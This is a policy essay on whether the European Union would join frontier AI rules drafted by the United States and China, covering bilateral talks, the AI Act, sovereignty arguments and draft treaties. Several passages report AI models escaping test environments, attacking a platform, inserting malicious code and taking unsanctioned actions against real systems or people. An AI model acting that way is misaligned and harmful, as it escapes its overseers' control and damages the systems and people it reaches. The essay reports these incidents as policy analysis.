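# Would the European Union accept frontier AI rules written by the United States and China?

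## The question and the state of US-Chinese talks

If the United States and China drafted a binding agreement on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and opened it to other countries, the European Union could join it, refuse it or ask for changes. No such text exists as of early December 2026. The two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on a dialogue about risks and benefits, and a US minister has described an understanding on military AI that neither side has published, but none of these is a treaty. No EU institution has stated a view on a US-Chinese text, so an answer has to be inferred from what the EU has signed, legislated and turned down before.

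The agreement would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train general-purpose models on very broad data, and users can apply them to many tasks, from writing software to analysing documents. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so a deal between only two governments could have a wide reach. Because each new release can change which models are the most capable, the drafters of a treaty would need a definition that adjusts over time.

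### How a two-power treaty takes in other states

A treaty binds only those that consent to it. Two powers that want others to join include a clause that sets out who may do so and on what terms. They also name a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original treaty and receives the formal papers of those that join. A state accedes to a treaty when it joins after others have settled the text. Such treaties can be negotiated quickly. In 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow settled the text of a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water within two weeks, and their governments then opened it to every other state.

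Accession differs from negotiation mainly in how much of the treaty a government can still change. A government that is negotiating can trade one clause for another and withhold its consent until the definitions suit it. A government that accedes takes the text as it stands. It may be able to attach a reservation, a declaration that it does not accept some provision, but the drafters can forbid reservations, and treaty law prohibits any that would defeat the treaty's purpose. After joining, it can propose amendments, but the two founders could block them if they had given themselves a veto. It probably has the most influence before it joins, when it can tell the drafters what would have to change. The more they want it to join, the more attention they will pay.

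### What the Washington and Shenzhen meetings produced

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. The White House then announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not for a particular level of capability. China's State Council confirmed both items but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two statements side by side. The difference in wording is small, but the two governments do not yet use the same name for what they have agreed to discuss, and a treaty would need one definition of it.

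The dialogue grew out of trade diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place within the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, shortly before the summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. In a speech in New York in November, Bessent described a forum in which each side would share how it tests advanced models before release and tell the other about serious incidents. He made no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The dialogue is an exchange of information between economic officials and lacks most of what a treaty negotiation would have, including a draft.

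Even the incident channel is unfinished. The September announcements did not specify which AI incidents would warrant a call or what notice each government would owe the other. The nearest precedent is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, but *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, points out that both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

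Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Before the talks, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. But afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In The Epoch Times, Frudd (2026, *Bessent*) quotes him more fully as favouring "moderate regulations for safety purposes" so long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd also reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" at the White House the next day.

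These statements may be consistent if Trump objects to rules that come from international bodies but would accept rules that he and Xi settle between themselves. Nobody in his administration has said this, and he may have said different things to different audiences. But if this reading is right, it matters a good deal to Europe, because other governments could only accede to such rules.

Xi's position was steadier. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary of the talks also promised more cooperation on AI, though neither side announced a major breakthrough.

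Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC on 20 November, saying that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. He did not expect the understanding to affect competition between the two countries, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides would still have to decide which operations count as major.

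Little has followed so far. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next AI dialogue, but no public account of that session seems to have appeared, and it is unclear whether it took place. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time in 2026. According to the same article, the two militaries have made slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents because US officials disagree among themselves, even though accident prevention is a much older and better understood subject than AI.

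### Reasons to doubt a deal

Before the September summit, the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, asked its fellows what to expect on AI. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collects their replies, most of which were gloomy. Kevin Allison saw no realistic path to an agreement because, he argued, the two governments mean different things by risk, with Beijing concerned above all to protect the Communist Party. He expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks, and the summit produced almost exactly that. Elly Rostoum pointed to the deal of the mid-2010s in which the United States and China promised to stop hacking each other. She thinks hardly anything remains of it. Her point is perhaps more troubling than Allison's, since negotiators can sometimes write around a disagreement over definitions, but a record of lapsed promises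 would make either side ask for inspections that the other would find hard to grant.

Rivalry over computing hardware makes such inspections even harder to imagine. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In the interview in which he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said that the United States had to stay ahead and called Chinese models dangerous. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents have rebuffed calls from within the US technology industry to slow development. A treaty that only required each side to test its models might still be possible, but one that limited what either side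 could build would require both to change their stated policies.

Neither government has declared a preference for a two-power text that others later join. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). In September 2026, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson whether the bilateral dialogue would suffice as a framework for global AI governance. The spokesperson answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Before a US-Chinese text could reach Europe, Beijing would have to set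 that position aside or find a way to bring a bilateral draft to the UN.

Some evidence points the other way. Emily Otto, another of the fellows whom Lewis and colleagues asked, sees common ground in the problem of control, because either government would want to stop an AI system that had begun to improve itself in directions nobody intended. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report, describes a compatible view among senior Chinese academics at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December. They opposed a slowdown but favoured cooperation with the United States on safety, and one of them, Gong Ke, proposed treating AI somewhat like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what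 developers must do before they release a system. These advisers and commentators do not commit either government, but their views suggest that a first text, if one is ever written, might require developers to test models and report incidents without limiting the pace of development.

### Why the question matters to Europe now

A deal looks unlikely in the near term, but the EU still has reason to consider its answer, partly because the proposed talks overlap with its own law. Bessent's agenda includes testing before release and the reporting of serious incidents, and the EU has already legislated on both for the most capable models. If Washington and Beijing agreed on their own definition of "incident" or their own list of tests, European regulators would face a rival set of definitions even if the EU never joined. The Tribune's article urges India to help shape such terms before the two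 powers present them to everyone else as settled, and this advice applies at least as much to Europe.

Timing also matters, because two governments can negotiate a treaty in private and present it finished, as more or less happened with the test ban, and the EU decides slowly. Some signs suggest that European governments already worry about being excluded. In late November the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers jointly supported international rules on military AI and a role for the UN in making them. John Gong, an economist in Beijing, said that European states do not want to be outside the discussion of AI governance, according to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which took his remarks from the South China Morning Post. However, Gong is judging from outside Europe, and one Dutch statement does not represent the EU.

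The European Union has 27 member states, which have handed part of their law-making power to common institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and usually negotiates treaties for the EU. The Council, made up of national ministers, adopts most laws jointly with the directly elected European Parliament. The Council also decides whether the EU signs and concludes a treaty, and for many treaties it needs Parliament's consent. Member states keep important powers, above all over national security, so a treaty on frontier AI might also need their separate agreement.

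The EU's main AI law is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. It binds organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work, and any company that puts AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, including companies based in California or Hangzhou. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but a separate part covers general-purpose models and places extra safety duties on the most capable ones ("models with systemic risk"). The Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, or most of the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

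A European government or institution could respond to a US-Chinese text in three ways. It could refuse to join, arguing that Europe should not live under rules it had no part in writing. It could join because the text would bind the two countries whose companies matter most, which no European law can do on its own. Or it could try to draft a text first with other states, building on the joint call for control of frontier models that leaders from 20 countries and the EU issued in September, so that Washington and Beijing would have an existing text to consider when they began their own.

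## The case for refusing a text Europe did not write

The argument for refusal has four premises. Europeans should live under rules made by bodies they elect. Neither the United States nor China shares the aims of the AI Act. Whoever writes the first text decides which models it covers and who may revise it. Europe already relies heavily on the two countries' technology, and taking their rules as well would deepen that dependence. No EU institution has argued this about a US-Chinese text. The premises come from officials and commentators who were mostly discussing American demands that the EU change its own laws, so we can only infer that any of them would also refuse a treaty.

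### Rules from elected bodies

The Commission bluntly defends its right to legislate. On 29 June 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU and its member states had a sovereign right to regulate any economic activity on their territory, according to an Armenian report, mitk.am's *Բրյուսելը հակադարձում է Թրամփի տեխնոլոգիական սպառնալիքներին* (2026). Two days later he said of a planned technology dialogue with Washington that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2026), in *What Von der Leyen said in her State of the Union address*, insisted that Europe's destiny must stay in European hands, though she was talking about threats to Europe in general.

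The EU's institutions would have less say over a finished treaty than over an ordinary law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no chapter on general-purpose models; Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations. They could only accept or reject a US-Chinese text, not amend it.

Europeans could still reject the treaty, since the EU would join only if its own institutions agreed, so it would not bind them without the consent of people they elected. The EU would also be objecting to something close to what it does to others. Companies around the world follow EU rules to keep access to its market, and governments sometimes copy those rules into national law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) warns that the AI Act's reach abroad could amount to regulatory imperialism,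 and *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that companies do not make rules legitimate by complying for fear of losing a market. A defender of refusal could answer that the AI Act binds foreign companies only for what they do in Europe, while a treaty would bind the EU at home. This legal distinction is fair, but it will not persuade a Guatemalan company that has no comparable market to turn to.

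Europe's elected politicians don't seem opposed to dealing with the two powers either. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, found broad support for cooperation with both the United States and China in the European Parliament's October 2026 debate on global AI governance. The members disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI.

### Two drafters with other aims

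The AI Act is meant to encourage the use of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The second Trump administration has objected to EU digital law since its first weeks, when Vice President JD Vance was confrontational at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. That November the Commission offered a concession, a "digital omnibus" that would soften several laws, including the AI Act. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed it and tied any cut in the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium to a weakening of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which restrain the largest online platforms. Commission vice-president Teresa Ribera called this "blackmail", and *Thrown under the omnibus*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), agreed. By January 2026 the administration had also threatened sanctions and an entry ban on the former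 commissioner Thierry Breton, according to Інше ТВ's *ЄС готує закони для зменшення залежності від іноземних техгігантів у 2026 році* (2026), citing Euractiv.

Cooperating with the US did little to ease its pressure on the EU. On 25 June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, a non-binding, US-led alliance on AI supply chains. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, taken from the French site Mediapart, described this as vassalage. The next day Trump threatened new tariffs on EU countries that tax digital services. The State Department then called the EU's plans for technological sovereignty protectionist and recommended deregulation for AI and chips. Regnier promised a swift and decisive response to any unilateral measures.

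In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and Trump accused the EU of plundering American companies. Anthony Whelan, who heads the Commission's competition department, told the Financial Times in September that geopolitical pressure had not made the Commission drop investigations of American companies, according to *欧盟委员会* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, says in IEP Bocconi's *Alberto Alemanno* (2026) that Trump's return had an immediate chilling effect on the officials who enforce these laws, and that the institutions have tactically delayed a decision in a major Google case. If he is right, the Commission's public replies do not reliably predict how it would respond to a treaty that Washington badly wanted Europe to join.

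Most of these disputes concern platforms and taxes, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier AI. But they suggest that an American draft would require less of developers than EU law does.

China differs from the EU in other ways. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to undermine state power. Chinese law protects individuals against companies, for instance in how they handle personal data, but offers little protection against the state. The AI Act restricts governments as well as companies. It bans social scoring and allows the police to use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow cases. In its diplomacy, Beijing speaks more of fairness between countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes "AI for All" so that Western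 companies cannot monopolise the technology, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A government can hold this aim sincerely and still give its citizens few rights against AI used by the police.

But two governments can write a useful treaty without having common aims, and a third can join it without sharing theirs. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, though they agreed on very little besides the danger of nuclear tests. An AI text could likewise cover model testing and incident reporting without addressing social scoring or free speech.

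Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, also argued in September that the United States was reaching the same protections as Europe through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). California's 2025 law on frontier models supports her only in part. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that the law's main categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in EU law. Later that month Virkkunen said the EU would keep seeking international agreements on AI safety despite American opposition (mitk.am, 2026, *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին*). She has not said whether she would accept one that Washington and Beijing wrote, but a flat refusal would be hard to reconcile with that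 policy.

### What a first draft decides

A treaty on frontier AI would have to define which models it covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, ten times as high. A treaty that used California's threshold would leave out models on which the EU already places extra duties. The threshold would also need regular revision, and the treaty's founders could keep control of it. Under the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, for example, an amendment needs the votes of all three original parties, however many other states have joined.

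A US-Chinese text would have few rivals on the details of AI evaluation. Schwab and colleagues examined the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found 136 provisions on evaluating AI. The great majority specify a type of test but not what result would count as a failure. If the US and China defined failure first, other governments might well adopt their definitions because they had no others.

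The San Francisco Declaration, an extension of Pax Silica, is a small example of how later signatories start from definitions that others chose. The United States and nine partners signed it on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which sets out a common understanding of "sensitive technologies" and provides for working groups to build on it. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries had objected beforehand to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. The EU was not among the first ten signatories, although Key4biz, in *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, expected it to sign within days. Because the declaration is not binding, starting from others' definitions is less of a disadvantage than it would be in a treaty.

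However, going first does not guarantee influence. The EU passed the first binding law on general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had adopted that category by name. A first draft probably lasts only if whoever writes it also controls something others need. The United States and China do, because they host the developers, so the premise is more convincing for them than for Europe. This does not mean the EU should stay out. If the founders controlled the body that revises the rules, a member might have a weak vote on the next threshold, but a country that had refused to join would have no vote.

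### Strategic autonomy and dependence

Strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of being able to act and make rules without depending on another power. The idea comes from defence. In 1998 the French and British governments declared at Saint-Malo that the EU needed a capacity for autonomous military action, and the EU's 2016 Global Strategy made strategic autonomy an official ambition. When Europe ran short of imported medical supplies during the pandemic, officials extended the term to trade and industry. In technology they more often speak of digital sovereignty. Burwell and Propp (2026) note in *Digital sovereignty* that this phrase still has no clear definition, although everyone who uses it seems to want Europe to depend less on others and protect its own interests better.

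EU officials now apply this language to frontier AI. When the 27 national leaders met in Dublin in November for their first discussion of AI, António Costa, who chairs their meetings, asked in his invitation how Europe could become a leading and sovereign player in strategic parts of the AI value chain. A week earlier, Małgorzata Nikowska, a head of unit in the Commission's AI Office, said that Europe could not give up its ambition at the frontier because its sovereignty and competitiveness were at stake. mitk.am's *Ջենսեն Հուանգի անկումը* (2026) reports both remarks. Both were about building models, and neither official mentioned treaties.

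The worry became concrete in June 2026, when Washington restricted exports of the newest models from the American developer Anthropic, and European officials and companies could not rely on getting them. Washington lifted the controls at the end of the month, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Euronews published an opinion article titled *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026).

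A treaty might add to this dependence in two ways. In *Pax Silica*, the partisan Austrian magazine Freilich quotes the French economist Julien Pillot, who warns that after years of building systems to American-defined standards, Europe would find it too expensive to leave them. He was writing about supply chains, but the same could happen with tests and safety procedures that two governments had designed around their own companies' models. The EU would also be relying on a bargain it could not see. Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* reports that European leaders already fear that any part of US policy could change in a deal with China. Pax Silica suggests that new conditions could also arrive after a country has joined. In August a leaked State Department letter told 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives,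 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*.

Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, argues that digital sovereignty makes countries duplicate one another's investments and leaves them all with mediocre technology, according to Telepolis.pl's *Europa idzie na wojnę z Chinami. USA sojusznikiem*. He has an obvious interest in saying so. A harder problem for advocates of refusal is that Europe depends on the chips and models it buys, and it would keep buying them whether or not it signed anything. On the day Regnier called EU law non-negotiable, he also said the Commission wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about access to its Mythos model.

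### Whether others follow Brussels

Refusal would be easier to defend if EU rules were spreading anyway, because Europe could shape AI abroad without a treaty. Many people expected this in early 2025. ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) urged the EU to set the standard while Washington declined to, and *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reported the view that Europe's large market might make the AI Act a de facto global standard.

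Schwab and colleagues found that several governments had since adopted the Act's category of high-risk systems, which depends on what people use an AI system for. That is the part of the Act least relevant to a US-Chinese text, which would cover models based on what they can do. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide rules requiring developers to assess risks, and the South Korean law does not mention catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would impose duties on developers or other providers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Across all 20 jurisdictions, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes more European influence in developing countries, but cites critics who doubt that EU rules suit their economies or that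 their regulators could enforce them.

The Brussels effect works through companies as well as governments. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than two. Privacy law is the usual example, but the evidence is mixed. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular websites treated visitors from different countries. The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to tracking companies for visitors from Germany or Spain than for visitors from outside the EU. About 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, which the study counts as a moderate Brussels effect, but many others gave the protection only to Europeans.

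AI companies might divide their markets even more easily. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full EU paperwork. They contrast it with a 2025 argument that companies that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, may follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and few companies would want to maintain a separate model for Europe. Both arguments could be right about different duties, because a company can produce a report only for Europe, but a safeguard trained into a model usually applies wherever the model is sold. The EU's influence over frontier models would then depend on the decisions of a few American and Chinese companies and on EU enforcement, which the postponement of some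 AI Act duties in 2026 has not made more credible.

### Models that Europe does not control

In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, Alicia García Herrero (2026) argues against European confidence. She grants that Europe has the most complete set of legal tools, with model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds already in the AI Act. But she says that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to use them, and that Europe makes few of the products it regulates. "Rules without leverage are not governance," she writes, comparing Europe's rules to customs controls on other people's technology, which hardly work for digital goods.

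The accidents of summer 2026 support her argument. In July a model under testing escaped its environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That month, as Schwab and colleagues note, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its tests. The EU's main leverage is access to its market, but these incidents happened during testing. A model can do harm in Europe before its developer has tried to sell it there, and the AI Act mostly does not cover a model that a company uses only internally in California or Hangzhou. A treaty between the United States and China could cover such models.

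If the United States and China made their developers contain dangerous models during testing, Europeans would be safer whether or not the EU had signed the treaty. By refusing, the EU would miss out on whatever the treaty reserved for its members, such as warnings of incidents, access to test results or a vote on revisions. If the treaty offered none of these, the EU would have little reason to accept rules it had not written.

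## The case for joining a text that binds both AI powers

The main reason for the EU to join would be that only Washington and Beijing can regulate how the developers of the most dangerous models train them or use them internally. Those developers are American and Chinese, and EU law reaches their models mainly when they want to sell them in Europe. Neither government is likely to restrain its own companies much unless the other does the same. If Europe stayed out, the agreement would be weaker, and Europe would have nothing comparable to put in its place. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen came close to parts of this argument in September 2026, when she called for slower development of frontier AI, but she did not endorse a US-Chinese text.

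### Who builds the models and who can stop them

Europe builds hardly any of the most capable AI models, which are the ones that worry governments. A report on industrial AI that the Commission received on 30 November counted 59 notable models from the United States in the previous year, 35 from China and two from Europe, including the UK, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*. A notable model is not necessarily a dangerous one. Europe also received only 5 to 6% of the world's private investment in AI.

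The AI Act gives the Commission some view of how developers train the models they sell in Europe, because it requires them to document training and testing.

In June 2026, Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it would have to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers instead, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ ζητά κοινή γραμμή με τις ΗΠΑ για τα προηγμένα AI μοντέλα* (2026). This exposed Europe's dependence, but it also supports joining, because Brussels could neither have given such an order nor reversed it. If Europe wants it to be possible to stop a dangerous model before its release, it needs the home governments that have this power to agree to use it.

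Even without a treaty, the United States and China could each regulate how their own developers train models and use them internally. But US officials and some technology executives argue that slowing down could hand China an advantage, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) point out in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*. An obligation on both countries would answer this argument better than any national law could, provided that each side could check on the other. Such checks would be difficult because outsiders can hardly see how a company uses a model internally.

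How much Europe's absence would matter depends on what the agreement required. If it only required developers to test their models and report incidents, it would cover nearly all of them without Europe. If it limited training, developers could continue wherever they found enough computing power outside the agreement. Europe can offer them little computing power today, but the Commission plans seven "AI gigafactories", data centres where companies could train advanced models, and is raising around €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The November report also recommended that Europe increase its share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. The United States and China would not want to leave that much capacity outside a treaty that limited training.

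Europe would also still have the AI Act if it stayed out, though the Act would leave the same gap as before.

### The State of the Union speech

Von der Leyen addressed the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 16 September. The week before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had supported him, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

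Von der Leyen named AI and climate change as the two issues that would decide Europe's prosperity and security, and her argument about AI rested mainly on hacking. She said models in development would "allow hacking on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them. She also warned about self-improving models, which can help build more capable versions of themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, she treated recent cases in which AI agents had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code as a sign of worse to come. The heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU that it was time to slow down on such models and "to pace the frontier". She argued that governments should be as clear about the danger as the people who develop the technology.

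Von der Leyen then promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support the industry's own efforts to slow down. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech's pledges, lists the meeting. She gave no date for it, and no public report that it has taken place seems to have appeared by early December. She offered to support voluntary action by companies, which would not bind them or their governments.

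In a passage that may matter more for a treaty, von der Leyen said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and people across Western Europe then mastered. She argued that European industry has high-quality data and can put AI to work in factories, hospitals, farming and energy grids. She had sounded more ambitious in Paris in February 2025, when she said that "global leadership is still up for grabs", according to teiss' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*. If her newer view is right, Europe would lose little by accepting limits on frontier development, because it would gain mostly from using models that others build. But she also said in September that Europe needs more computing power and its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security.

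The speech had a mixed reception. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she was not thrilled to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the technology industry to loosen digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thought she was unusually direct about the dangers. But he said she did not set clear red lines, propose independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, or say what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

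Members of the European Parliament were also divided, and the sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This is a fair criticism of a plan that relies on Brussels to slow developers down, but it is also a reason to welcome an agreement between the governments that could do so.

### What von der Leyen has not endorsed

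Von der Leyen has not drawn that conclusion in public. The AI pledges in the Commission's summary mention neither China nor a treaty. They cover work on model evaluation and verification with "like-minded partners", and in the speech she named Canada and the United Kingdom. According to Eunews, she also said that the AI Act puts the EU "in a position to help shape global efforts" on AI safety, so she might not be content to sign rules that others wrote.

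Von der Leyen (2026), in *State of the Union 2026 Address*, did not present either power as a partner on AI safety. A report by the German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI*, describes her as taking a stand against Trump, who had played down the dangers of AI and written of a "sick conspiracy" against it. Earlier in the speech, she had complained that the EU runs a trade deficit of €1 billion a day with China and depends on it for more than 80% of many critical raw materials. She did say that the EU and China shared an interest in finding solutions, but she was talking about trade.

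At the G7 summit in France in June, she had suggested that Europe and the United States lead together. She said independent bodies should assess AI models before release, just as aircraft makers test their planes before they fly, and she asked Washington to share access to the best models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that diplomats discussed a group of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, that would receive the most advanced models. Some of the diplomats saw this as a way to stop China from catching up. The EU would find it awkward to pursue such a group while joining a treaty that China had helped to write. The two could probably coexist if the treaty covered only testing and incidents, but not if it promised every member access to the same models.

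António Costa left more room for China. After chairing the leaders' meeting in Dublin in November, he named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places where the EU could promote international safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). China belongs to the G20 and the United Nations. But the EU already takes part in all three, and Costa was talking about the EU helping to write standards there.

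### Drafts for others to join

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much stronger agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Its first article bans parties from developing or deploying superintelligence by any means. Parties must also help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent such development in countries that have not joined. MIRI's team chose this wording because it thinks a promise not to assist others, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is too weak for a danger that must not occur even once.

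For a latecomer, the most important rule concerns hardware. Only parties to the text could do certain kinds of AI work, and only under international supervision. The same restriction would apply to owning or operating chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The EU's planned gigafactories might well fall under this rule. The EU could keep them under supervision if it joined, but members would press it to give them up if it stayed out. This is a strong incentive to join, but it would leave Europe with little real choice, and anyone who already objects to rules from Washington and Beijing would object to that even more.

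An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development by limiting the computing power developers may use. It borrows principles from arms-control treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the paper, few people had tried to put such proposals into treaty language, despite many calls for international agreements.

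Both drafts go far beyond anything the two governments have discussed, so they are more useful for working out what a strict text would require Europe to do than for predicting what Europe might be asked to sign.

### If the text is weak

If a first agreement required only tests and incident reports, Europe might gain little from joining, and developers could cite the treaty in Brussels as a reason to relax the AI Act. A supporter could reply that even a modest duty to test and contain models before release would apply in places where EU law does not, and that the parties could strengthen it later.

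It is doubtful that a weak text would be strengthened later. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground nuclear tests. A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Europe should probably judge a weak text by what it would do when it first takes effect.

The case for joining would also depend largely on whether the treaty set a floor, which lets a party keep stricter rules of its own, or a ceiling, which forbids them. The EU could join a weak floor with little change to its own law. A weak ceiling might oblige it to repeal parts of the AI Act for very little in return, and in that case it would do better to refuse.

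### If the founders exempt themselves

Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily open its military or intelligence systems to inspection, and the most capable commercial models are useful to both. Mythos, for example, finds flaws in computer code, which helps defenders repair them but could also help attackers exploit them. Trump cited national security as the reason for his order in June. A treaty that exempted any model a government considered important to its security might not cover the models that von der Leyen warned about.

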